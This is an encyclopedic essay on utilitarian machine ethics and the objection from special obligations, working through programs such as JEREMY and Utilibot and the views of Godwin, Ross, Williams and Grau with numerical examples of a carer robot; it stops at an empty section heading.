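# Utilitarian machine ethics and the objection from special obligations

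## How a utilitarian machine decides, and what a special obligation is

Utilitarian machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that estimate how much good or harm each available act would do to everyone it affects, and then choose the act with the best total. It is a branch of machine ethics, in which computer scientists and moral philosophers try to make machines' behaviour towards people morally acceptable. The objection from special obligations is that a machine that only adds up welfare has no obvious way to account for what someone owes to particular people. Most people think that a nurse owes her own patient something she does not owe a stranger, and they think much the same about parents and their children, or about anyone who has made a promise.

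Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, asked how robots ought to behave once they could roam freely, starting from the Three Laws that Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots in 1942. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 "ethical machines", some of them running programs and others plans detailed enough to build. Researchers often call such a machine an artificial moral agent, meaning that someone has built it to choose or recommend acts on moral grounds. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious.

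### Act utilitarianism

Act utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, where everyone's welfare counts equally. Its classic defenders, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, took welfare to consist of pleasure and the absence of pain. Later utilitarians have often defined it differently, for example as the satisfaction of people's preferences.

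The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry splits classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, so a philosopher can reject one and keep others. Four of them bear directly on special obligations. The first is that only consequences make an act right or wrong, so nothing that happened before the act can do so by itself. The second is that the thing to maximise is the total good minus the total bad. The third is that a benefit to one person matters exactly as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. The fourth is that outcomes rank the same from every standpoint, including the agent's and a bystander's.

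Utilitarianism judges an act by its effect on total happiness, not by how many people benefit, so the old slogan about the greatest happiness of the greatest number is slightly wrong. If an act gives three people 1 unit of happiness each and takes 4 units from a fourth, it is wrong even though most of them gain, because total happiness falls by 1.

The claim about consequences is the one that makes promises hard to account for. A promise someone made yesterday is not a consequence of anything they can do today. A classic utilitarian therefore gives the promise itself no weight, and holds that breaking it is wrong when, and because, doing so will leave people worse off.

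### JEREMY

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a small program that calculates the utilitarian sum. It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the version in which welfare is pleasure minus displeasure.

The user enters a description of an act and the name of a person it would affect, then picks one of five levels for what that person would experience, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three levels for how likely the experience is. The user repeats this for each affected person and for every other act under consideration. JEREMY converts the five levels of pleasure to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and converts "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not very likely" to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each act, and displays the act with the largest total. If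 two acts tie for the largest total, it displays both, because on this theory both are right.

In symbols, write u for a person's pleasure score and p for its likelihood. The value of act *a* for *n* affected people is

V(a) = p₁(a)·u₁(a) + p₂(a)·u₂(a) + … + pₙ(a)·uₙ(a)

and the program picks the *a* that makes V(a) largest.

JEREMY's scale is very coarse. No act can score above 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 or below −1.6 for any one person, so a ruined weekend and a death may well receive the same rating. Bentham wanted the calculation to reflect how intense a pleasure is and how long it lasts, and Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, agreed that following the theory would probably require some scale for both. JEREMY combines them in one rough estimate. A finer scale would not answer the objection from special obligations, because it would change only the numbers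 that go into the formula, and the objection is to the formula itself.

### Ana and the three strangers

Suppose a household robot is assigned to look after Ana. Ana and three strangers nearby all need help now, but the robot cannot be in both places. If it stays with Ana, she will very likely benefit greatly, and the strangers will be no better or worse off than before. If it leaves, each stranger is somewhat likely to benefit greatly, but Ana is very likely to suffer some distress.

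| Person | Robot stays | Robot leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| First stranger | 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Second stranger | 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Third stranger | 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| **Total** | **1.6** | **2.2** |

JEREMY recommends that the robot leave, because leaving makes Ana 2.4 worse off but the strangers 3.0 better off in total, a net gain of 0.6.

Fairly small changes to the case reverse the result. With two strangers instead of three, leaving scores 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 and the robot stays. With three strangers whom the robot is "not very likely" to help, leaving scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the robot also stays. So the program has no bias against Ana. Its answer will often match what a devoted carer would do, so the objection needs a case where the two differ.

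### Why designers liked the theory

Anderson and colleagues wanted a moral theory that is consistent, gives an answer in every dilemma, can be followed in practice, and agrees with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism met all of these requirements except the last. The theory scores every act on one scale, so there is always a highest total or a tie. They also argued that an ideal version of JEREMY might well follow the theory better than a human could, because a programmer can make it calculate strictly, stay impartial and consider every possible act.

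Others have made the same case since. A piece published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that a machine would compute utility more reliably and more impartially than humans ever could. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a robot builder gives the more practical reason that a robot can estimate consequences by simulating itself and its surroundings before it moves. Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* argues for the theory on the grounds that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise.

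JEREMY does only the easy part of Ana's case, which is adding up four rows. The hard part is knowing that the strangers' chance is 0.5 and not 0.2, and the user has to supply that number. Anderson and colleagues claim that a machine could follow the theory as well as a person, and might do better, but only "given the same data". A theory's ease of coding is a good reason to try it first, but a weak reason to think it true.

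Anderson and colleagues were troubled that utilitarianism conflicts with intuitions about rights, because it can permit killing one person to save five. Their example doesn't involve a special obligation, such as a doctor's to a patient or a parent's to a child. They soon abandoned the theory for a list of several duties drawn from the philosopher W. D. Ross.

### Utilibot, and two jobs for a moral theory

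JEREMY gets its numbers from a form that a person fills in, but a robot in a kitchen would have to produce its own. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) sketches how one might do so. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence published the proposal in its symposium papers that autumn, along with a paper by the JEREMY team on implementing ethical theories (AAAI, 2005).

Utilibot would estimate a person's state of health from wearable sensors, using a Bayesian network, which is a model that links variables by conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a stroke given high blood pressure. Another Bayesian network would track household dangers, such as the chance of a fall given a wet floor. A further module would link the robot's possible actions to their possible health outcomes and score those outcomes from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. A fever of 104°F might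 score −800. Finally, a planner would choose the robot's actions. JEREMY compares single acts, one decision at a time. Utilibot's planner would need to consider sequences of acts, because mopping a floor now changes which acts are safe in ten minutes. Cloos therefore treated the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices in sequence. Its solution is a policy, which gives the best action for every state the robot might be in.

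Cloos also had to answer the familiar complaints that a utilitarian machine would need to know what will actually happen and to trace every effect on every person for all time. The answer relies on the distinction between a *criterion of rightness*, which specifies what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure*, which is the method an agent uses to choose. Most utilitarians have offered their principle as a criterion, and Bentham himself did not expect anyone to run the full calculation before every moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but golfers don't calculate forces before they swing. Cloos therefore kept utility as the criterion and let the robot choose by maximising *expected* utility, the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

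Ana's case shows how the criterion and the procedure can differ. Suppose the robot leaves but fails to help the strangers. By the classic criterion, which depends on actual results, leaving was wrong because it only distressed Ana. The procedure was still sensible, because leaving had the higher expected value, 2.2. The two can differ much more than this, since a builder who accepts the utilitarian criterion can install a procedure that involves no adding up, such as "always stay with the assigned person", if robots that follow it do more good over the years.

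In Cloos's plan, Utilibot 1.0 monitors a single user. A second person enters the calculation only in version 3.0, which adds tools from game theory to handle the change. Until then the robot would look perfectly loyal, but only because its sum included nobody else. The same thing can happen by accident with JEREMY, which is impartial only among the people whose names the user enters. A user who forgets to enter the three strangers will get the answer "stay".

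### Special obligations

A special obligation is a duty that an agent owes to particular people because of a relationship, role, promise or past act. Philosophers usually contrast special obligations with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* entry contrasts two cases. If you see someone slip poison into the drink of the person next to you at a bar, you have to warn her. Anyone on your stool who had seen it would have the same duty, simply because she is a person in danger, so this is not a special obligation, even though it may look like something you owe to her in particular. Now suppose you have promised a friend to remind him, whenever he starts to drink, that he gave up alcohol for Lent. Other people at the bar may know about Lent too, but they have made no promise, and the promise is part of the basic explanation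 of why you have to speak up. A special obligation requires some tie or history, while being close by or well informed only puts a person in a position to carry out a duty.

Common-sense morality recognises many such ties. Parents have duties to their children, and grown children to their parents. Friends owe each other help that they don't owe to acquaintances. A promise binds the promiser to the person who received it. Roles also carry duties, such as a professor's duties to her students. Someone who receives a favour has a reason to return it to that benefactor and to no one else. Ross lists this duty of gratitude alongside keeping promises and making amends for wrongs. *The Possibility of Special Duties (1986)* describes such duties as coming from an agent's own identity, ties and history, and as binding nobody else. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The special obligations objection*,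 add that relationships such as parenthood and guardianship seem to give rise to duties of protection that are more stringent than the general duty to do good to strangers.

People acquire these ties in different ways. They make promises deliberately, but they don't choose their parents. *Duties of special relationship* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) points out that commitments to friends are mostly tacit. Some philosophers, known as voluntarists, think that only ties a person has chosen can bind. Roles raise another difficulty, because a role can carry firm expectations without having any moral force. The commandant of a concentration camp had a job description, but it gave him no moral reason to do anything. Ana's robot has something like a role in relation to her, so the fact that somebody assigned it to her is not enough to establish a special obligation.

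McNaughton and Rawling also distinguish special obligations from constraints. A constraint rules out some acts however much good they would do. The constraint against torture, for example, protects every human being. A duty to keep a promise can also stop an agent from doing the most good, but the agent owes it only to the person who was promised.

### Partiality

Partiality means giving some people's interests more consideration than others' because of one's relationship to them. Lange (2022) treats it as an obvious feature of ordinary life: people see themselves as owing more to their children, spouse and friends than to other people, and are more affected when those close to them do well or badly. Partiality overlaps with special obligation but is not the same thing. A woman who buys her sister a better birthday present than her neighbour is being partial, though perhaps no duty requires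 it. A man who repays a loan to someone he dislikes is meeting a special obligation without acting out of warmth.

The philosopher Bernard Gert defined impartiality as relative to a group and to a kind of action. An agent is impartial towards a group, in some respect, if the agent's actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) entry gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial among her children in the care she gives them and impartial among the job candidates, but not at all impartial between her children and everyone else's. The entry also shows that impartial conduct can be wrong. A father who tosses a coin to decide which of his two sons gets the family heirloom is impartial between them, but he acts wrongly if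 he has already promised it to one of them.

Utilitarians hold that an agent should be impartial toward everyone in everything it does. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that no one's good matters more than anyone else's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and that a rational being ought to aim at the good of all. Under this principle, called impartial beneficence, one should promote everyone's welfare equally, whatever their relationship to oneself.

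### Aims that refer back to the agent

Philosophers describe the issue more exactly by distinguishing agent-neutral aims, which are the same for every agent, from agent-relative aims, which refer back to the agent who has them, as in "keep *my* promises". Derek Parfit introduced the terms, and Thomas Nagel, who had earlier drawn much the same distinction in other words, adopted them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry illustrates it with a phone call. Let *p* stand for any person at all. Here are two principles that might explain why someone should phone a friend:

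- If the call will make someone happy, *p* has a reason to make it.
- If the call will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has a reason to make it.

Under the principle about "someone", the friendship is incidental, and calling a stranger would be just as good if it caused as much happiness. The principle about "*p*'s friend" makes the friendship part of the reason. Formally, only the second principle mentions *p* in its condition, so the same rule gives different people different reasons.

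The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* entry explains that special obligations give people distinct aims, since I have to care for my family and you for yours. A utilitarian can agree that parental care is good, but that only yields the common aim of having as much parental care in the world as possible. This aim differs from looking after your own child, and the two would conflict for a parent who could get two other families to take better care of their children by neglecting her own.

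Suppose Ana's robot and a neighbour's robot each run JEREMY on the same emergency and have the same actions available. They will get the same answer, because JEREMY's input screen has no field for which robot is running it, and a robot with agent-relative aims would need that field.

### The anonymity property

If Ana and the first stranger, Bea, swap places in the table, Bea gets 1.6 if the robot stays and −0.8 if it leaves, and Ana is one of the three who get 1.0 if it leaves. The totals are still 1.6 for staying and 2.2 for leaving, so JEREMY's answer is still to leave. The program takes names as input but uses them only to keep the entries apart.

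Economists who study social choice call this property anonymity. Write wᵢ(a) for person *i*'s entry, the product pᵢ(a)·uᵢ(a), and let π be any reshuffling of the *n* people. Then for every act *a*,

w_π(1)(a) + … + w_π(n)(a) = w₁(a) + … + wₙ(a)

Utilitarianism satisfies anonymity because numbers have the same sum in any order. Anonymity is central to the view, and theorists include it among the axioms they use to characterise it. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, characterise a utilitarian ranking for infinite populations partly through a weaker, related axiom, which says that rearranging two distributions of welfare in the same way never changes which is better.

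For a finite group, the milder condition is enough if the ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose a distribution *x* were better than its reshuffled version πx. Reshuffling both in the same way preserves their ranking, so πx must be better than ππx, and so on. Repeating the reshuffle enough times returns everyone to their starting place, so *x* would have to be better than itself, which is impossible. The same argument rules out πx being better than *x*, so the two must be equally good.

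A defender of special obligations can agree that the name "Ana" should make no difference to the robot's decision. If JEREMY's form also had a box for each person's relationship to the robot, we could swap Ana and Bea in two ways. In a complete swap, Bea takes over both Ana's numbers and her status as the assigned person. Any reasonable rule should then give the same verdict as before, including the rule "put your assigned person first". In the second swap, only the numbers change places, and Ana remains the assigned person. A rule that favours the assigned person gave a reason to stay in the original case, but now gives a reason to leave, because leaving is what helps Ana. JEREMY's totals stay the same. The dispute is over this stronger kind of anonymity, which requires the machine to treat two situations as the same when the welfare figures are swapped but the relationships are not.

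Relationships can still affect the sum through people's feelings. Suppose Ana has come to rely on the robot, so that its leaving would be very displeasurable for her instead of somewhat displeasurable. Her entry falls to −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, and the total for leaving drops to 1.4. This is less than the 1.6 for staying, so the robot stays. Philosophers call such an obligation derivative, because it comes from the general duty to promote welfare and lapses whenever the figures change. The robot's tie to Ana counts only as a cause of her distress. If a stranger in Ana's place stood to suffer just as much from the robot's leaving, the total would still be 1.4.

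## What the objection says

Set out in steps, the objection from special obligations runs as follows.

1. Sometimes an agent has a special obligation to one person, and ought to help that person even though another available act would produce more total welfare.
2. Machines that look after people, act for them or advise them will face some choices of this kind. The obligation may be the machine's own, or it may belong to the person it acts for or advises.
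3. A machine that follows act utilitarianism always chooses or recommends the act with the greatest expected total welfare.
4. Such a machine will therefore sometimes choose or recommend an act that is wrong, because the act breaches a special obligation.
5. Designers should not build a machine that chooses wrongly in these cases if they could build one that chooses better overall.
6. So if a better design is possible, designers should not build the act-utilitarian machine.

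Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions and the rest are premises. The opening premise allows that a special obligation can be outweighed. In Ana's case, a critic only has to hold that a net gain of 0.6 is too small to justify leaving her, and can agree that the robot should go if thirty strangers need it. The argument also needs the premise about design, because a critic with no better machine to offer may have found a fault in the theory but hasn't shown that anyone should build something else.

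This argument is only about which act the machine picks. People who press the objection often have other complaints as well. They may think the machine stays with Ana for a bad reason, that it ignores a promise someone made to her, or that it wrongs her in particular when it leaves. Answering one of these complaints often leaves the others unanswered.

### The wrong verdict: Godwin's fire

The best-known case comes from William Godwin, an English anarchist philosopher who thought the impartial verdict was correct. In *Political Justice*, first published in 1793, he imagined a fire at the palace of Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai. A rescuer can save either the archbishop or a servant, but not both. Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin believed had cured thousands of readers of some error or vice. Godwin concluded that the rescuer should save Fénelon, and that the servant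 ought to prefer this too, even though he would die.

Godwin then made the servant a member of the rescuer's family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) entry, the servant is a chambermaid who is the rescuer's mother in the first edition, and the rescuer's father in later editions. Godwin's verdict stays the same, and he asked "what magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that it should overturn an impartial judgment.

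Godwin's reasons go a little beyond adding up welfare. He thought Fénelon was worth more partly because a person with higher faculties can enjoy a more refined happiness, and partly because of the good the book would do. Scholars still dispute whether Godwin was strictly a utilitarian because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have understood the general good largely as the growth of the human intellect. That dispute hardly affects the fire case. Any theory that ranks acts by a good that is the same for every agent implies that the rescuer should save Fénelon if his survival does more for that good, even if the rescuer is the chambermaid's child.

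Godwin also argued that two men who each prefer their own benefactor "cannot both be right", because one benefactor can't be both better and worse than the other. This works against anyone who believes that his own mother's life is objectively worth more than other people's, but not against someone who says only that he should save his mother and you should save yours. Those duties are agent-relative, so two people can both be right about them, just as they can both be right to go home to different houses. Godwin assumes that a duty to favour someone must rest on that person's greater worth, which defenders of special obligations deny.

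Godwin allowed that in ordinary cases a man should provide for his wife, children and relations before strangers, because society distributed help so haphazardly that each person in need had to have someone to turn to. But he said we should accept this argument only with great caution, since more urgent cases would "perpetually occur" and override it. He never gave up his verdict about the fire, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how he later gave family affection a larger role, both as a source of knowledge about how to benefit people and as a reliable motive in everyday life.

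Chappell and Meissner hold a similar position today. They say that if a parent can save either her own child or five others, the right act is to save the five, although the right attitude is to love her child and even to feel a special obligation to it. They also give reasons to distrust the intuition that she should save her own child. Social and evolutionary pressures may have distorted our judgments about whom to favour. Most people favour compatriots over foreigners and the living over future generations, and these preferences can look arbitrary on reflection. Partiality has also historically included discrimination by race, sex and religion.

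This is a good reason to be suspicious of loyalty to large groups. It is a weaker reason to doubt that promises bind, since people can make promises to foreigners and to people they dislike. Parental love is harder to judge, because evolution has surely shaped it, but that doesn't settle whether it is justified. The disagreement is fairly hard to resolve. Someone who accepts that the rescuer should let his mother die has not made a logical error, and a critic who finds that verdict incredible can do little more than say so and look for other grounds for rejecting it.

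### The right verdict for the wrong reason

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought utilitarianism could go wrong even when it told people to do the right thing. *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* (Grau, 2010) quotes a passage in which he describes a man who can rescue either his wife or a stranger. Suppose an impartial theory permits the man to save his wife, perhaps because the world goes better when spouses look after each other. His wife might still hope that his whole reason for saving her was that she is his wife. In Williams's words, he has "one thought too many" if he also needs to think that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this.

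Ana's robot has the same problem even when there are only two strangers. It stays, as a devoted carer would, but only because staying scores 0.4 higher than leaving, and it would leave if there were a third. A robot with the rule "stay with the assigned person" would stay in both cases, so in practice a bad reason may become apparent only in a later case.

Williams's point is about more than reliability. A wife can rely completely on a husband who would never abandon her for anyone, but if he checks every time that morality allows him to save her, he still has the extra thought.

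A utilitarian will probably reply that nobody should be calculating while his wife drowns. On this reply, utilitarianism is a criterion of rightness, and the best decision procedure for a husband may be to act on love. Grau doesn't think this is enough. Even if the theory permits the husband to stop thinking like a utilitarian, it justifies that permission by the general good, and this justification is what Williams found troubling. The philosopher Michael Stocker similarly complained of a split between a person's motives and the theory's justification for acting.

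The reply answers part of the complaint, since the husband need not have the offending thought. But it can't make the marriage a basic reason. It is less clear how much this matters for a machine, and Grau doubts that Williams's worry applies to one with no personal commitments.

### Promises and gratitude

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross argued that utilitarians neglect the moral importance of past acts such as promises. In his example, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone to whom you have promised nothing. The other consequences are equally good. A utilitarian has to say that you should break the promise, but Ross thought this was plainly not our duty. He observed that an ordinary person who keeps a promise is thinking much more about the past than about the future, and that making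 a promise puts you in a new relation to a particular person. In his view, utilitarians recognise only one morally important relation between people, that between a possible benefactor and a possible beneficiary.

Ross's example rules out the usual utilitarian explanation of why promises matter, which is that breaking one normally disappoints someone and damages trust. Ross already includes those effects in the totals he compares.

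Suppose Ana's robot promised her last night that it would stay with her today. The promise can change JEREMY's answer only if it changes someone's expected pleasure. It usually would, since Ana would be more upset if the robot left after promising to stay. But if her memory is failing and she has forgotten the promise, that extra distress disappears, and the promise has no weight in the sum. Most people would find it odd if a carer's promise stopped counting once the patient forgot it.

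A utilitarian can answer that our intuitions about promises come from a world where breaking them nearly always has bad effects, and that we can't switch those intuitions off when we consider an example where it doesn't. They can add that nobody could detect a difference of one part in a thousand anyway. This may explain why people are so confident about the 1,001 units, but it explains less well why they would also want the robot to keep its word to a forgetful Ana when the stakes are somewhat larger. Ross allowed that a large enough good could justify breaking a promise, and promise-keeping is only one of several duties on his list.

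Gratitude also depends on past acts, and here too the objection directly contradicts Godwin. He held that gratitude is no part of justice or virtue if it means preferring someone because *you* were the one who benefited. He thought a benefactor deserves esteem for the good will his act showed, and deserves it equally from everyone. Godwin insisted that this multiplied the debt to a benefactor rather than abolishing it, since you should now be grateful for what people do for others as well. He thought you would often still favour your own benefactor, because you have better evidence of his worth than of other people's.

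In Godwin's theory, the past matters only as evidence. If the robot learned that a stranger was just as kind as the neighbour who had once repaired it, the repair would give it no further reason to help the neighbour first. For Ross, the repair, or the promise, would in itself be a reason to help.

### The person with a claim

If the robot leaves Ana when it ought to have stayed, a utilitarian can say that it did wrong because it produced less welfare than it could have. Critics add that it wronged *Ana*, because she had a claim on the robot that the strangers lacked. She is therefore the one who may complain, and somebody now has to explain or apologise to her.

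Utilitarians can accept that people have claims. Godwin wrote that if a neighbour needs ten pounds that you can spare, he has as complete a right to it as if he held your written bond, and he "may justly complain" if you keep it. But the right lasts only until someone can show a better use for the money. By this standard, Ana may complain if the robot abandons her for two strangers. If a third arrives, her entitlement passes to the strangers and she can no longer justly complain.

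In ordinary morality, a claim on us can persist even when we are right not to meet it. Ross noted that when we rightly break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress, we still feel some compunction and think we should make it up to the person we let down. One could therefore accept JEREMY's answer that the robot should go to the three strangers, and still think it ought to find someone else to sit with Ana or make amends when it comes back. A utilitarian robot would do these things only if they raised the total at that point, and not because it had failed her.

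Grau separates objections about what a theory demands of the agent, such as Williams's, from objections about how the agent treats the people affected. His example of the second kind is John Rawls's charge that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons, because it lets gains to some people make up for the suffering of another. Ana could make this charge, but so could anyone who loses out when a machine chooses greater gains for others. Her own complaint is narrower because it depends on her having had a claim on this particular robot.

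### Whose relationship is at stake

The tie considered so far, between a robot and the person it looks after, is probably the most doubtful kind. Assigning a robot to Ana doesn't by itself create an obligation, and if the robot owes her nothing, it breaches no duty of its own by leaving. Her claim may instead be against the company that sold the robot or the relative who arranged her care. In that case the complaint about the past is stronger than the others, because the company or relative may well have given Ana an assurance that the robot's departure would break. The complaint about reasons seems the weakest, since it depends on whether the robot has motives that could be the wrong ones.

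When a machine acts for someone, that person's special obligations matter, whether or not the machine has relationships of its own. Suppose Ana sends the robot to fetch her young son from school, and on the way it meets three other children who would gain more from its help. Few people doubt that Ana has duties to her son, and if the robot stops to help the others and leaves him waiting, she fails in those duties.

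*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) builds this arrangement into its model of moral theories for machines. Each theory file names an "agent", the person, family or business that the machine reasons for and that will be responsible for what it does. The machine can't be the agent. The agent selects the moral theory, and ideally the machine makes the choice the agent would have made. By this standard, a machine that applies utilitarianism for a mother who isn't a utilitarian misrepresents her, even if utilitarianism is true.

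But acting for someone can't mean taking that person's side in everything. Rautenbach and Keet describe a smart home that detects domestic abuse. It may call the police if it reasons on behalf of the whole family, but stay silent to protect the abusive husband if it reasons on his behalf. A machine takes over only the duties its user really has, and a husband has no duty to hide his own violence.

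A machine that only advises raises different worries. The person can still refuse its recommendation, so a wrong verdict does less direct damage. But an adviser usually gives reasons too, and Williams's complaint applies most strongly to those. If the husband at the water's edge asks a machine what to do, it might tell him to save his wife because the expected total is higher by 0.4. The advice is correct, but it gives him the thought that Williams wanted him to be without. If he asks about a promise, the machine may not mention that having made it is a reason to keep it. And if he breaks the promise on the machine's advice, he has wronged somebody and has to put it right himself.

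### Bad totals and bad estimates

When a utilitarian machine does something that looks disloyal, the cause may be utilitarianism itself or just a bad calculation. Grau finds both readings in a scene from the 2004 film *I, Robot*. A robot saves the hero, Del Spooner, who has a 45% chance of survival, instead of a young girl who has an 11% chance. Spooner never forgives the robot. Perhaps it calculated badly, since the girl had more years ahead of her and probably more people who would miss her. A utilitarian should have tried to save her if her survival was worth more than about 4.1 times as much as his (0.45 ÷ 0.11). Grau thinks Spooner's real grievance is that the robot calculated at all.

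The girl had no special tie to the robot, so the scene isn't a case of special obligation. But it suggests a test for cases that are, which is to correct the estimate of consequences as far as possible and see whether the complaint still holds.

**Russell's hypothetical robots.** The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that a robot's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. The robot would start out uncertain about those preferences and learn them from people's behaviour. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* reports a talk in which he illustrated how much fine-tuning such machines would still need. One of his hypothetical robots abandons its family to help impoverished people in Sudan. Another has the opposite fault and delays plane flights to suit its user's dinner plans.

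On JEREMY's scale, the robot needs to help only a few people abroad for leaving to score higher than staying. If it stays with a family of four and very likely makes each of them somewhat happier, staying scores 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. If leaving upsets them to the same degree, that counts as −3.2, but seven people abroad, each somewhat likely to benefit greatly, add 7.0, so leaving scores 3.8.

A careful estimate might well reverse this. A machine designed to load a dishwasher may be of little use in a famine, and the family could perhaps do more good by selling it and donating the money. If robots regularly left their owners, people would stop buying them, and then nobody would get any help from them. But suppose that the robot is a capable nurse, that it has allowed for all these effects, and that leaving would still do more good. The family will object as strongly as before. They can no longer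 object to the estimate, only to the fact that the sum gives their needs no more weight than anyone else's, so in this case the fault, if there is one, lies in the aggregation.

The case is also harsher than Ana's in one respect. The robot can return to Ana once the emergency of the strangers near her is over, but severe poverty persists and keeps giving the robot a reason to stay away. Godwin expected such urgent cases to occur perpetually, and he would presumably have told the robot to go. Some readers will agree, since the people abroad may need the robot far more than a family that can afford one. But even these readers might say that the company that sold the family the robot had broken its word.

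Rautenbach and Keet tested their model on a case in which the Doe family's smart home detects that the teenage daughter is smoking marijuana in her room. The family lives in a conservative state where the drug is illegal. The system can alert the police, tell the parents, speak to the daughter or do nothing, and it reasons on behalf of the family as a whole.

The utilitarian module scores an act by how well it satisfies human needs such as safety and esteem. Informing the police would harm the family by invading their privacy and possibly leading to a fine or an arrest, which would hurt their esteem. It would also benefit the public by supporting the precedent that people report every crime, which promotes safety. The public contains many more people than the family, so when the module weighs the benefit against the harm, it rates informing the police as a good action.

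The reasoning in this case isn't good utilitarianism, though the case looks like a perfect example of a machine betraying its household for the greater number. The reasoning counts the people affected but leaves out how much each of them gains or loses, as does the old slogan about the greatest number. Suppose calling the police reduces the daughter's welfare by 1.6 and each parent's by 0.8, a total loss of 3.2, and the town has 10,000 other residents. The call is worth making only if those residents gain more than 0.00032 each on average. Reporting one teenager for smoking in her bedroom might not achieve even that, and it could easily do harm if other families heard about it and unplugged their smart homes.

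The same mistake could arise in JEREMY in a different way. Its smallest positive entry for a person is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so a user who wanted to record a tiny benefit for each resident would have to enter either nothing or values that total 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000.

The module also checks only whether calling the police does more good than harm, while a utilitarian has to consider whether any other act would do better. Telling the parents may well be better. Rautenbach and Keet say, in discussing egoism, where only the family's interests count, that it would deter the daughter effectively without involving the police. If so, it would achieve much of the benefit with much less harm, and a competent utilitarian house, like an egoist one, would probably tell the parents instead.

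Utilitarianism doesn't look unusually disloyal beside the other modules either. The modules based on Kant's ethics and on the Ten Commandments both select the police. Only the egoist module keeps the matter inside the family, and it does so because it treats the family as a single self with interests to protect, not because of any duty the parents owe their daughter.

Most of what is shocking about the smart home therefore comes from a crude estimate, but a smaller problem remains even with a careful one. The file for the family's utilitarian theory records that the machine reasons for the Does, but its principles treat everyone's needs alike, so that entry has no effect on how much the daughter counts. In the egoist file, the same entry determines whose needs count at all. The utilitarian house would report the daughter, just as it would report a stranger's child, if a careful estimate showed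 that the town would gain slightly more than the Does would lose.

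## Whether the objection applies to a machine with no personal life

If the objection from special obligations requires an agent with a personal life, it might not apply to a utilitarian machine. An impartial theory can intrude on the marriage of the husband in Williams's example, but Ana's robot has no spouse, friends or personal plans. Grau first argued along these lines in 2006 and expanded the argument for a 2011 collection on machine ethics. He concluded that a machine can escape one classic objection to utilitarianism but not another.

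### Grau's argument

Grau thinks a machine can escape what he calls the integrity objection, which is about what utilitarianism does to the person who follows it. The name comes from Williams's claim that the theory attacks people's integrity in the literal sense of being whole. People's projects and commitments hold their lives together, and a utilitarian has to be ready to drop any of them whenever that would do more good. Grau counts Stocker's complaint about the split between motive and justification, a kind of moral "schizophrenia" in Stocker's words, as part of the same objection.

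In her essay "Moral Saints", the philosopher Susan Wolf described people whose lives are completely dominated by morality. Their other desires are "not simply sacrificed but removed, suppressed, or subsumed", and it becomes hard to find a personal self in them. Wolf concluded that we need not always do what morality requires, which isn't quite the same as saying that it requires too much.

Grau finds the objection fairly powerful against human utilitarians. But a robot's builder largely decides whether it has projects that could conflict with morality, and can avoid the conflict by leaving them out. The robot could still be conscious, as long as it lacked what Grau calls an "existential" self, the kind that can wonder whether its life is meaningful. He thinks it may even be wrong to build a moral robot and burden it with commitments that it must keep setting aside.

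The remaining objection, Rawls's about the separateness of persons, applies however the robot is designed. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person gets both the pain and the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society, even though the person who suffers may not be the one who benefits. In Grau's example, a doctor kills one healthy, lonely patient and uses the organs to save five others, which violates the patient's rights whether the doctor is a human or a robot.

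Grau therefore thinks that robots should not treat humans on utilitarian lines, and that a utilitarian machine would be a bad adviser to people whose acts affect others. But he thinks that robots that could feel but had no individual identity should treat each other as utilitarians do, and that we should treat them that way too. He borrows a position that the philosopher Robert Nozick described but did not fully accept, on which we may sacrifice an animal, but not a person, for a greater total benefit. Grau puts these robots in the same position as the animal. He makes an exception for any robot that is an individual in the way a person is.

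The proposal is hard to keep separate from the treatment of humans. Suppose two robots down the street have broken down, and parts from Ana's robot would repair both. If only robots count, using the parts is a clear gain of one working machine. But Ana would lose her carer, and if she had a claim to that robot, a rule meant only for robots would have overridden it.

### What the separateness of persons protects

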